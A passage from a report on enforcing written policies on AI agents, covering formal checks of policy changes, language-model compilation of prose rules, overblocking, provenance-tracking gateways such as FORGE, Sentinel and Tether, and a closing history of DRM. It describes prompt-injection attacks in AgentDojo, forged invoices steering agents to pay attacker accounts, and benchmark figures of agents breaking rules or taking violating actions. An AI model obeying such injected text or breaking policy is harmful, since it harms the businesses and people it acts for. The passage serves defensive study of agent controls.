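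They also replayed an example from Barth and Mitchell. One licence allows a single play of song a, b or c, and another, with a date limit, allows a single play of d. The user can play a and then d. If the seller widens the dated licence to cover a or d, playing a first uses up that licence under the phone rules, and the user can no longer play d. The number of allowed sequences of up to two plays rises from 11 to 15, but one of the original 11 is no longer allowed. Agenra did not certify the change. The researchers modelled the published rules and did not run any phone's software.

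Checking a change took about a tenth of a second. When Agenra can't certify a change, it can search every sequence of calls up to a chosen length, but the search time rises steeply with length. For the report-sending agent, a search to six steps took 0.8 seconds and a search to eight took 154 seconds.

The proofs assume that the gateway handles one call at a time and that outside services return the same results under both policies. They also rely on unverified Python code that translates the policies and passes on the calls, and on each tool doing only what its description declares. In one test, a batch tool deleted more than its registration declared, and the gateway let the extra deletion through. The proofs don't cover counters that reset on a schedule either. For the invoice company, they would apply to changes in its quotas within one day, but not to the reset at midnight.

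The 51 changes aren't a sample of real maintenance, so the results don't show how often companies make harmful changes or how many useful changes Agenra could certify. The one change taken from real software doubled a message quota in an app builder called Dyad, and Agenra certified it.

### Choosing a remedy for the invoice policy

The invoice company could avoid most of these problems by using a small language. Cedar and the gateway's counter would be enough, because clauses 1 and 2 need no conditions that depend on other policies, and a single daily counter avoids overlapping permissions. The company couldn't write shared quotas, such as a pool of payments that two departments can both draw on while each keeps some of its own. If it needs those, it can let the gateway reassign earlier charges, or keep a fixed order and check each change as Agenra does. Reassignment wouldn't prevent A from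 being deleted twice. Preventing that requires a separate limit on each object.

A formal definition of ODRL matters more when several programs read the same policy. If the company uses one engine, that engine's behaviour determines what the policy means, and the company can test it. If its auditor or a supplier uses another engine, the two may give different answers in cases as simple as Billie's unpaid Tuesday. Two mathematical definitions exist, but they don't help until everyone involved adopts the same one, which had not happened with W3C's draft in 2025. For now, the company would have to specify which definition or engine it relies on.

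Machine-checked proofs can rule out mistakes that people and tests would easily miss, such as the lost deletion of B. But they prove facts about the rule as written, and writing clause 2 as a formal rule involves many decisions. If the bank rejects a payment, the company has to decide whether the attempt counts towards the daily three. Agenra counts failed calls, because a call that seems to have failed may still have taken effect. Dyad gives the message back to the user's quota when sending fails. Both rules are exact and easy to compute, and both fit the wording "at most three payments a day".

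## Whether a policy keeps its meaning when prose is turned into rules

Most policies start as prose, which leaves details open, such as how to treat rejected payments. When a company has a language model turn its policy into compiled rules, the model settles many of these details, and the company may not notice.

A compiled rule can refuse requests that the company means to permit, or permit requests that the company means to refuse. If $I$ is the set of requests the company means to permit and $P$ is the set the rule permits, the first error, called overblocking, affects the requests in $I \setminus P$, and the second affects those in $P \setminus I$. A program can compute $P$, but $I$ exists only in the prose and in the minds of the people responsible for it. Any test of a translation therefore has to use a substitute for $I$, such as a second set of rules or a benchmark's score, and the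 test is only as good as that substitute.

### How much of a policy can become rules

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks. In 61%, the agent received no rules, and in another 24% it received only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", with no explanation of the word. A model could turn such a goal into rules only by inventing a definition.

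They then went through three more specific policies sentence by sentence and judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each requirement. It could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for a customer-service agent, 17 of 18 for a voice assistant in a car, and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records. That makes 93 of 126, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only a simple check, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

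Kang and colleagues found that the tool call alone was enough to check 14 of 43 airline requirements. This share looks much lower than Hong and colleagues' 74% because Hong and colleagues also allowed checks that add a parameter to a tool, look up a record or have software ask the customer for confirmation. The 74% is still a rough guide, since it depends on their own judgement and the medical policy came from GPT-5.2 and an automated hazard analysis, not from a hospital.

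The requirements that code couldn't enforce concerned tone, fabricated information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. Some of these become enforceable if the company rewrites them. One policy tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check for that word, but a customer who writes "please refund me for the delay" would get nothing despite having asked explicitly.

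### How NOMOS compiles a policy

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns a prose policy into rules for a gateway in four passes:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". It has to pick the condition from a fixed vocabulary, and each condition comes with code that tests it. The model does this five times, because its answers vary.
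3. A program checks every candidate for defects, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five runs produced.
4. A program writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a log of the repairs and rejections.

The third pass uses no model and no solver. It needs the list of tools and two tables that people prepare with the vocabulary. For each condition $c$, $\text{Enable}(c)$ lists the tools that can clear the condition, and $\text{Reads}(c)$ lists the arguments that its code looks at. If a candidate blocks the tools in $T$, the compiler reduces that set to

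$$T'=\{t\in T:\ \text{Reads}(c)=\varnothing\ \text{or}\ \text{Reads}(c)\cap\text{Args}(t)\neq\varnothing\}\setminus\text{Enable}(c).$$

It drops every tool that lacks the argument the condition needs and every tool that could clear the condition. If no tools are left, it rejects the candidate.

For example, a clause in the benchmark's retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by looking up the customer's email address, or name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked all tools, including the two lookups that perform the authentication, until the customer was authenticated, so no customer could ever have been served. The compiler removed those two lookups from the rule because they are in $\text{Enable}(c)$, and kept the rest.

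The table counts the defects in the two policies that Yu and colleagues used for their main tests, both from τ²-bench.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Rule demands the customer's confirmation for mere lookups | 5 | 0 |
| Condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the system could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
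| Rule covers "all tools" and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total with structural defects | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |
| Rules finally enforced | 10 | 5 |

The percentages are shares of candidates, so a mistake that the model repeats in several runs counts several times. They don't give the share of clauses that the model misread.

The errors were in how the candidates combined real tools and conditions; none named a tool that doesn't exist. A stronger model made some of these errors too. When a frontier model compiled the airline policy, one of its rules required authentication before any of the 14 tools could run. The system had no authentication tool, so the rule would have refused every call. In a separate trial with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work as written.

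### Rules that work but mean something else

A rule can pass all these checks and still reverse the policy. In a third domain, a telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the policy allows them.

Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying conversations, recorded without a gateway, in which the agent had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in them. Their compiler flags any rule that refuses at least 90% of the calls to a tool in such conversations. Another rule used the same condition to stop the agent from reconnecting a phone line while a bill was overdue. It would have refused none of the 44 reconnections, so the compiler kept it.

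Small errors in turning a policy into rules can go undetected. The airline policy forbids modifying basic economy flights but lets passengers pay for a better cabin on the same flights. The compiled rule blocked the tool that does both, so it refused at least four legitimate upgrades in the sample that Yu and colleagues examined. Their hand-written rules, which they used to count violations, contained the same error, so comparing the two sets of rules couldn't reveal it. The error surfaced only when a model given the full policy flagged the refusals as wrong.

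### What the compiled rules did to the agents' work

The main trials used gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open-weight model, as the agent. The table compares the agent with and without the gateway. A violation here is a call that changed a record and broke one of the hand-written rules.

| | Airline: without, with | Retail: without, with |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed a record | 353, 116 | 611, 582 |
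| Share of those calls that were violations | 66.3%, 2.6% | 30.8%, 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2%, 47.6% | 52.4%, 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4%, 47.6% | 41.0%, 47.8% |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the gateway, which refused 226 attempts. Most of its earlier changes were violations, so a large drop was to be expected. The higher completion rate is weaker evidence that the agent still did useful work. An agent that refused everything could score up to 48%, because 24 of the 50 tasks call for refusal. The gateway brought gemma to 47.6%, and a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, reached 46.8% while making just 28 changes in 250 conversations. One would expect these scores if the gateway mainly made the agents better at refusing.

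Retail is a better test because the agent made nearly as many changes as before. Violations fell from 188 to 40, and the small drop in completed tasks was within the margin of error.

The apparent size of the improvement depends on how one reads "confirmation". The hand-written rules require a new "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the rates without a gateway are only 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, and the rates with one are 2.6% and 5.3%. When Yu and colleagues had a frontier model judge a sample of 160 calls, it disagreed with the hand-written rules on 77 of them. In 30 of these, the judge was wrong about a fact that the records could settle, and in 43 it read the policy differently.

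The compiler also left clauses out. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 concerned two clauses it had produced no rule for. One limits where a refund can go, and the other stops customers from exchanging an item for itself. The hand-written set had also lacked working rules for both until that audit. An omitted clause is hard to notice because the existing rules all work properly.

Compiling the rules automatically didn't seem to make them worse. Agents completed 47.6% of airline tasks under the compiled rules, 42.8% under the hand-written ones and 46.4% under the frontier model's. A verifier in the style of PolicyGuard did about as well, at 47.2%, but took 74% longer.

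### A rule that stops the work along with the attack

The clearest case of overblocking comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the messages and web pages that an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own. In the part set in the office chat program Slack, the compiled rules allowed the agent to post to a channel, add a person or open a link only if the agent's user had named that channel, person or link.

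Successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. In a typical task, the user asks for a summary of an article a colleague posted, and the agent finds the link in a message, just as it would find an attacker's link. In the travel tasks, where users tend to name the hotel they want, ordinary success fell by only five percentage points.

An automatic repair caused much of the loss. One of the original Slack rules checked an argument called `recipient`, so it never blocked calls to the several tools that lack that argument. Under the original rules, agents completed 57.1% of ordinary tasks and 14.3% of attacks got through. The compiler's check for missing arguments then replaced the condition with a broader one, which accounts for the rest of the drop. This made the rule effective but no closer to what the policy's readers would want. A company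 that needs its agent to follow links in messages would have to change the policy, because a compiler can't find an exception that isn't written there.

### Cedar on a medical policy

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, compiled the 88-rule prose medical policy from Hong and colleagues' study into Cedar. One model writes the policies, and two critics check them. The first critic is ordinary software that looks for syntax errors, names that don't match the tools, rules that can never apply and rules that contradict each other. The second is a model that checks whether the Cedar text matches the prose. The model that wrote the policies then revises them in response to both critics.

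They then replayed recorded runs of medical-records agents through the result. In their headline figures, Cedar blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record. The rate was as high on ordinary tasks as on tasks designed to provoke violations. These are the figures for ordinary tasks, with 300 runs in each row:

| Tools given to the agent | Runs blocked | Runs with an attempted write | Of those, blocked |
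|---|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 91 | 89 | 89 |
| One tool per operation | 173 | 84 | 79 |
| One tool per operation, with hand-written checks | 167 | 86 | 85 |

Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rates to coverage, because Hong and colleagues had written checks for 23 of the 88 rules and a fuller set finds more violations. That is probably part of the explanation. The agents had often failed to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before a write, or had done so in a form the software didn't recognise. The two Cedar rules requiring this fired 416 times each.

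But Hong and colleagues report that none of the 300 ordinary tasks tests for violations. A hospital whose agent could complete almost no ordinary writes would switch the rules off, and Mondl and colleagues warn that this can happen when rules are too strict. They didn't measure how many tasks the agent could still complete. In a live system, the agent could ask for the missing confirmation after a refusal, so the block rate overstates how much work would be lost.

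With the hand-written checks, agents completed 67% of the ordinary tasks, or about 200 of 300. Cedar left 133 runs in the last row unblocked. If both figures describe the same runs, at least 67 of the runs Cedar blocked had completed their task. Some of those may still have broken the policy along the way, so Cedar may have been right to block them. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocked calls to estimate how many were wrongly refused.

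Cedar also blocked 82 runs in the last row that contained no attempted write, although Mondl and colleagues state that such runs can't be blocked. This can happen because several of the rules in their appendix apply to lookups. The appendix also gives concrete reasons to suspect overblocking.

Nineteen of the 39 printed prohibitions cite the written policy. The other 20 copy checks from the program code of Hong and colleagues' server. One of the copied rules, which fired 280 times, refuses any medical order with a stated priority other than "stat", the hospital term for immediate. This is almost the opposite of the written policy, under which an agent shouldn't mark an order as urgent unless the user asked for that. Another Cedar rule enforces that restriction. Together, the two rules let an agent place a routine order only if it leaves the priority blank. A check for contradictions finds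 nothing wrong, because orders that really are urgent still go through.

Other rules add detail that the prose lacks. The policy tells the agent to retrieve only what it needs. For one of the four lookup tools, the Cedar version amounts to this:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"ToolCall::get_observation",
  resource
)
when { context.input._count > 50 };
```

Mondl and colleagues chose the limit of 50 per request themselves. Under this limit, an agent that needs one blood pressure reading may fetch 50, but a doctor who needs 60 for a chart can't get them in one request.

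A third rule implements an instruction to stop after a tool error and report it. It blocks every call while the last tool result is an error. The printed rules don't specify what resets that condition. If only a successful call resets it, the agent can never make another call, and the rule has the same fault as the authentication rule that Yu and colleagues repaired. By contrast, the rule that applies when a search matches several patients still allows patient searches, so the agent can narrow the results.

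Hand-written checks for the same policy instead raised GPT-5's success rate on ordinary medical tasks from 59% to 67% in Hong and colleagues' trials, probably because the agent could see from the error messages what to correct. An agent can therefore remain useful under strict rules, but these checks covered only 23 requirements, and people had tested each one against the benchmark's data.

### What each kind of check can establish

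Suppose a model compiles clause 1 of the invoice policy and writes `context.amountCents <= 5000`. The field is in cents, so this rule sets the limit at 50 euros. The table shows which checks would find this and other errors in the clause.

| Check | An error it finds | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and schema | The rule reads `amount`, but the tool call has `amountCents` | The 50-euro limit |
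| Solver, with no reference to compare against | Two conditions that can never both be true | The 50-euro limit |
| Replay of past payments | The 50-euro limit, since it would refuse most invoices | A limit of 50,000 euros, if nobody has ever tried to pay that much |
| Human review | A limit per invoice where the company meant per payment | A mistake that the reviewer also makes |

Replaying recorded requests against the rules is the easiest way to find overblocking, and AWS's Greenlight offers a version of this. Replay does little to find rules that are too loose unless the records include attacks or serious mistakes. A company can partly make up for this by writing test requests that the rules should refuse.

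A solver can do much more if it has something to compare the rule with. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, build such a reference before any policy exists. A model turns each sentence of the requirements into a small condition, and a reviewer approves or rejects it in plain English. A program combines the approved conditions into a floor $L$, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling $U$, the most that it may allow. The model then writes the policy $P$, and the solver checks for every type of request that

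$$L\subseteq P\subseteq U.$$

If the check fails, the solver returns a specific request that the policy gets wrong, and the model tries again. The system also prompts the reviewer to say whether a list of permitted cases is complete. For clause 1, the reviewer would have to say whether the agent may ever pay anyone who isn't an approved supplier, which the sentence leaves open.

On 200 test cases with known correct policies, 178 of the resulting policies permitted exactly the right requests, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Another 19 passed every check but were still wrong. In 17 of those, the floor itself included requests that should have been refused, so the solver correctly certified the policy against a mistaken reference. The test requirements were also clearer than most company documents, because a model had written them from exact specifications. Vatsa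 and colleagues haven't yet tested the arrangement with a human reviewer.

Evidence for translation into ODRL is weaker. In *AgentODRL*, Zhong, Huang and Du (2025) split complicated policies into parts, translate each part and return any syntax errors to the model for correction. On 770 policies, GPT-4.1 scored 99.9% for grammar and 97.9% for meaning, compared with 82.1% and 89.6% when it worked from a description of the language alone. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 92.0% for grammar but only 72.4% for meaning, so correct syntax doesn't guarantee a good translation. Two language models scored meaning by comparing each result with a checklist that another model had extracted. Zhong and colleagues didn't run the policies against any requests, so they didn't test for a problem specific to ODRL, which is that two engines can disagree about Billie's unpaid Tuesday even when the policy contains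 every element of the prose.

Human review is the only check in the table that compares the rule directly with what the company intended, but none of these studies measured how many errors reviewers find. People made the same mistake as the model in the basic economy rule, which suggests some caution about relying on reviewers. Reviewers would probably do better with examples than with code. The finance officer may not spot the fault in `amountCents <= 5000`, but would certainly object to a list showing that the rule refuses last month's 3,200-euro payment to Brandt Paper.

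### Who gets to write the rules

Although these systems accept plain English, a clause becomes a working rule only if somebody has already written code for its condition, so developers can write enforceable rules but end users seldom can. Yu and colleagues' vocabulary for the three customer-service domains has 34 conditions. For Slack, they first tried the four conditions they had written for banking, and 18.1% of attacks succeeded. To stop those attacks, they had to write two more conditions by hand and make the repair described above. The Cedar rules for medical records similarly depend on a program that searches the conversation for signs of a confirmation.

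Users could state limits each time they assign a task. Hong and colleagues consider it impractical to expect users to be exact every time, and if a model fills in the details, the rule is only as reliable as the model. Progent, which has a model write a policy from each request, let 5.6% of attacks through in Yu and colleagues' banking trials, whereas rules compiled from a written policy let none reach the attacker's account. Most of the failures came from requests such as paying a bill "like last month", which don't name the account, so a policy written from them can't restrict the payment to the right one.

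At the invoice company, the finance officer might want to hold every invoice from a supplier that changed its bank details in the past month. The officer can write that rule in a minute, and a model can turn it into Cedar just as quickly. But the gateway can't enforce the rule until a developer connects it to the date each supplier last changed its bank details. Until then, the officer can put the rule in the agent's instructions, where it has the same weight as any other prompt.

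## Whether the policy engine knows the facts a rule depends on

A rule that matches the company's intentions exactly still gives a wrong answer when a fact it depends on is missing or false.

Clause 1 depends on the list of approved suppliers. Anyone who can edit the list can let the agent pay a new company without changing the policy, so the list needs as much protection as the rule. It also has to stay current. If the purchasing department drops a supplier in March but doesn't update the list until May, the gateway will permit payments to that supplier for two months and log them all as complying with clause 1.

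Clause 4 depends on facts that the company may keep in several places or not record at all. The gateway needs the purchase order and a delivery record to detect a charge for goods that never arrived. It needs the contents of earlier invoices to detect a duplicate, and the supplier's previous bank account to detect a diverted payment. The rules can pass checks by both a solver and a reviewer even if some of these records are missing, for example because the warehouse has stopped recording deliveries.

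### Policy-invisible violations

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, studied agents that break rules because they can't see the relevant facts. In one example, which involves no attacker, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The agent does as asked and shares the whole folder, which holds a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The sheet is a staffing plan with guidance on pay, and only HR staff and managers may read it. HR had put it in the folder temporarily, and neither its name nor the folder listing shows the restriction.

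Wu and Gong, who work at the software company Atlassian, sort such violations into eight categories:

| Category | What the agent can't see |
|---|---|
| Context boundary | The conversation began in an internal channel, so its content must not go to outsiders |
| Text-output leakage | Figures that the user typed into the conversation are confidential |
| Oversharing | One document in a folder is restricted |
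| Audience restriction | Only a certain group, such as HR, may receive a document |
| Accumulated session leakage | A summary for an outsider draws on a confidential document that the agent read earlier |
| Cross-context dataflow | A confidential document is going to the outside party it concerns, such as a legal strategy to the opposing vendor |
| High-value resource protection | A routine-looking email thread belongs to a live legal matter |
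| Temporal validity | The recipient has left, or the contract has expired |

A payment in April to the supplier that the invoice company dropped in March would belong in the last category.

Wu and Gong wrote 60 cases in which the obvious action breaks a rule and 60 similar ones in which it doesn't. They ran five frontier models of the time on all 120, and people reviewed the 600 records. The models broke a rule in 286 (95.3%) of the 300 runs in which the obvious action would break one. Wu and Gong hid the decisive facts on purpose and told the agents to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions, so this figure doesn't estimate how often agents would break rules in real offices.

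Adding the general rules to the prompt, still without the facts, cut the violations to 122 of 300, or 40.7%. They ranged from 15 in 60 risky runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 51 for GPT-5.4 nano. An agent that knows some documents are for HR only can decline to share a file that might be one, but it has to guess whether the file is restricted. Wu and Gong didn't count needless refusals, so their figures don't show how much legitimate work the more cautious agents turned down.

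### Sentinel, with all the facts

Wu and Gong also built Sentinel, a checker that has the missing facts. It keeps a graph of people, documents, projects and groups, with labels such as "internal" or "inactive". Before an outgoing action, it makes a temporary copy of the graph, applies the action to the copy and tests seven conditions. It then returns Allow, Block or Clarify. Clarify means that the user has to decide, and Sentinel should also return it when the graph lacks a fact that a condition needs.

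For example, an agent reads an overview that partners may see and an internal financial report, then prepares to email a summary of both to an outside contact. Reading them breaks no rule. Sentinel keeps a record of both documents, and when the agent tries to send the email, it adds arrows in the copy from each document to the contact. The arrow from the financial report breaks the rule against sending internal information outside, so Sentinel blocks the email.

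Sentinel's verdict was right for 93.0% of the runs, compared with 68.8% for a baseline that searched the visible text for signs such as dollar amounts or the word "salary". Reviewers found 304 violations, including 18 in cases that Wu and Gong designed to be safe. Sentinel blocked 267 of the violations and the baseline blocked 122. Each also blocked five legitimate runs. Sentinel returned Clarify for ten of the 37 violations it missed, so a user might have stopped some of those ten.

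The test setup was very favourable because Wu and Gong wrote the cases, conditions and records themselves, and the records contained every fact the cases required. The baseline was simple, and they don't present it as a stand-in for commercial products. The comparison mainly shows how much a program gains from having the facts.

They then removed people and documents from the graph at random. This test counted only the 60 designed violations, all of which Sentinel caught with full records. On average, it caught 86.8% with nine-tenths of the entries and 51.6% with half. Removing one much-used outside contact cut the share to 76.7%, while removing any one of eight others made no difference.

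Wu and Gong express the limit as a fraction. If $V$ is the set of violations, $F(v)$ the facts needed to detect violation $v$, and $W$ the facts on record, they define

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|\{v\in V : F(v)\subseteq W\}|}{|V|}$$

and argue that no checker can catch a larger share of violations than this. That is true of a checker that lets an action through unless it finds something wrong. One that refused every email to an unknown contact would catch violations it had no facts about, but it would also refuse many legitimate emails.

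### FORGE and the origin of a bank account

The invoice company needs some facts that no database holds, because they concern what the agent has just read and done. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE (called PCAS when it first circulated in February 2026), a system that records such facts. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and tool results, with an arrow from each event to every later event that may depend on it. Its rules are written in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from recorded ones and always reaches an answer.

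Suppose the company wants the agent to pay only into bank accounts that it has reason to trust. Adapted from FORGE's rules, the policy looks like this, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```text
Tainted(e)  :- FromOutside(e).
Tainted(e)  :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).

Anchored(v) :- UserRequest(q), contains_identifier(q, v).
Anchored(v) :- KnownDestination(v).

Deny(a) :- Payment(a), Tainted(a), Account(a, v), not Anchored(v).
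```

The first two rules mark an event as tainted if it came from outside the company or depends on a tainted event. The next two count a value as anchored if it appears in the user's request or in a record the company maintains. The last rule denies a tainted payment to an account that isn't anchored.

Brandt Paper emails invoice 17, the agent reads it, and the agent calls the payment tool. The payment depends on the invoice, so it is tainted. The decision then turns on the account number:

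| Where the account number appears | Effect of the last rule |
|---|---|
| In the supplier database | No denial |
| Only in the invoice | Denial |
| In the finance officer's request to the agent | No denial |

The policy engine can therefore decide differently on two payments with the same payee and amount because their account numbers came from different places. The rule also works if the agent has been fooled, since forging an invoice doesn't add an account to the supplier database.

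The third row has a weakness because the graph starts with the officer's message, so if the officer copied the number from a forged letter, the graph has no record of the letter. The first row also has a weakness because any supplier's account counts as known, so the agent could pay Brandt Paper's invoice into the haulier's account. To prevent this, the company would have to replace `KnownDestination(v)` with a fact that links each account to its owner. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more general remedy. A model lists the action and recipients that the user's request authorises, and software traces the source of each value in the tool call and checks the value against the list. A directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. If a phrase isn't in the directory and the request doesn't spell out the address, the system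 blocks the call or asks the user.

Sometimes the origin of a value doesn't show whether it is the right one. If the officer asks the agent to pay the oldest open invoice, the right invoice number and all the wrong ones come from the same list. FORGE handles such requests by computing the answer from the list and comparing it with the agent's choice.

Agents also calculate new values from old ones. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) attaches a set of sources $O$ and a trust level $\tau$ to every value. A value calculated from two others gets

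$$O=O_1\cup O_2,\qquad \tau=\min(\tau_1,\tau_2).$$

If the agent multiplies a price from the company's own contract by a quantity from a supplier's invoice, the total is only as trustworthy as the invoice. Ordinary calculations, such as rounding, can never raise a number's trust level.

### What happens when a fact is missing

Datalog treats anything it can't derive from the record as false. So the effect of a missing fact depends on how the author wrote the rule, as with the daily cap in Cedar. The account rule denies payment unless the record shows that the account is anchored, so a missing database entry stops the payment. But a rule such as `Deny(a) :- Payment(a), Irregular(a)` denies payment only if the record shows that the invoice is irregular, so a missing fact lets the payment through.

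For clause 4, the company could require evidence that an invoice is regular: a matching order, a recorded delivery and the usual account. The gateway would send any invoice without all three to the finance officer. Services have no delivery note, so the gateway would hold every invoice for them until the company chose other evidence. With at most 15 payments a week, the extra review would be reasonable.

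Even this version has a gap, because the account rule applies only if the tool call contains an account number. A call that leaves the field blank would escape it. FORGE's policy has a separate rule that denies a tainted action when its destination is blank. No wording of the rule can protect against a false fact, such as an account number that a fraudster persuaded a clerk to enter in the supplier database.

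### What FORGE did to agents' work

On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's airline score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Some of the facts the rules depended on came from programs that searched the conversation for a request or confirmation, and these programs can misread a customer. In one airline task, the program that looked for cancellation reasons didn't recognise the customer's wording.

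The AgentDojo tests compare a policy that checks the origin of each value with a coarser one that stops an agent from taking consequential actions once it has read untrusted content. The agent was GPT-4o, an old model. In all three set-ups, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
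| No consequential action after untrusted content | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Check the origin of each value | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The coarse policy would be useless to the invoice company, because every payment starts with an outside document. Checking each value lets the agent read the invoice and still pay a known account, but in this test the checks prevented it from completing about a fifth of the ordinary tasks.

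### Rules that depend on history

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) attaches labels to files instead of to individual values. In its example, an agent is allowed to upload a public status report to an outside website. The agent then copies a sensitive inventory over the report and tries to upload it with the same command. Tether denies the second upload because the copy passed the label "Sensitive" to the report, and the same rule covers any number of intermediate copies.

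The rules are written in Lean, the proof-checking system that Agenra also uses, so Sistla and colleagues could prove properties of whole histories. For instance, they proved that no sequence of permitted actions can bring data labelled "Secret" into the agent's context. The proof doesn't check whether labels are correct. If somebody labels the payroll file "Public", the agent can read everyone's salary even though the theorem still holds.

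In tests on recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). The tests covered only runs where Tether could observe and interpret every action. Seventeen of the false alarms came from searches that opened every file in a directory. Tether treated the secret files among them as read, whether or not the agent had used their contents. A record can contain too many facts as well as too few, and the extra facts can lead a cautious rule to block legitimate work.

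Sistla and colleagues also estimate that records of this kind were not enough in 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other. In those runs, a person or a model would have had to judge the content, for example to tell whether the agent had made a malicious change to a program it was allowed to edit.

### Complete mediation

FORGE's guarantee that no forbidden action takes place depends on two conditions. The first, faithful observation, is that the recorded facts are true and include everything the rules need. The second, complete mediation, is that every relevant action passes the enforcement point before it takes effect. Without complete mediation, some actions can bypass the gateway even if it decides every request correctly. The gateway also can't count a payment that bypasses it, so clause 2 would then permit three more.

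A control can check only what passes through the point where it is installed. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) confirmed this in *guardscope* by comparing the decisions that controls logged with an independent record of what agents did. They found that no single control offers both broad coverage and a clear view of what the actions mean, and they recommend combining controls at different layers. For the invoice company, the most useful measure is probably to give the bank credentials only to the gateway and have the bank refuse payment orders from anywhere else. The company then has only one route to the money to secure and can worry less about what else the agent's software might do.

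Somebody has to test whether such an arrangement is in place, because neither the policy nor the agent's instructions can establish that. In four test incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

### Which facts belong in records

By keeping better records, a company can give the gateway any fact that a system or person already observes. Bank records show whether a payment went through, the purchasing department knows which suppliers it has approved, and the warehouse staff know whether forty boxes arrived. The company has to store these facts where the gateway can read them, assign someone to keep each one current, and prevent the agent from editing them. This is ordinary database work, though there may be a lot of it, and it would answer part of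 Felten's objection that a program can't determine the circumstances of a request.

A company can sometimes change its procedures so that someone checks a doubtful fact and records the result. If a letter says that Brandt Paper has changed banks, the company can require someone to call the supplier on the number already on file and record the outcome. The gateway then checks for that record before it pays into the new account.

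Other facts depend on judgement however good the records are. A gateway can confirm that a paper supplier's invoice for consultancy has no matching order, but somebody must decide whether the charge makes sense. Intentions also require judgement. *Kairos* (2026) accepts that authorisation often depends on intent that nobody can fully specify in advance. The monitor it describes covers all of an agent's inputs and outputs, but that doesn't remove the difficulty.

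Records of where values came from can still make the judgement easier. In *ToolFence* (2026), ordinary software labels each value in a tool call by whether it appears in the user's request, came from a particular tool or originated with the agent. A second model receives these labels with the request and decides whether to allow the call. For an irregular invoice, the labels could show that the account number came from the supplier's email, so the model would not have to infer this from a conversation that an attacker may have influenced.

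A system can also record a judgement once somebody has made it. The finance officer's approval of invoice 17 is a fact that a gateway can check exactly, including its date and the invoice it covers. However, Shivakumar and colleagues note that their own program verifies that an approval exists and uses it up, but doesn't verify that the reviewer judged correctly. If the officer glances at a forged invoice and approves it, the gateway will still pay it.

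## Why digital rights management fell short and which causes apply to agents

Even a policy engine with sound rules and good records has to work for years among people who sometimes want to do things it blocks. Companies have only recently started using such engines to control AI agents. Media companies have much longer experience with digital rights management (DRM), software that enforces a seller's terms on copies customers already have. They have used it for music, books and films since the 1990s, with mixed results.

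### Phones and the patents on a free language

The Open Mobile Alliance, the industry body that adopted ODRL for phones, released its first DRM standard in late 2002, using only a subset of the language. By autumn 2004 about 80 phone models supported the standard, according to a trade article excerpted in Cover Pages' *XML and Digital Rights Management (DRM)*. ODRL itself was free, and the article described the whole standard as royalty-free.

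ContentGuard claimed that its patents, some of which came from Xerox, covered every rights expression language, not just its own. MPEG LA, which licenses bundles of patents, offered the industry a joint licence from ContentGuard, Intertrust, Matsushita, Philips and Sony for one dollar per phone plus 1% of every payment for protected content, according to the technology news site CDRinfo. The head of the GSM Association, which represented about 650 mobile operators, called the terms "impractical, excessive and short-sighted", according to Pinsent Masons' *Mobile phone DRM too expensive say operators*.

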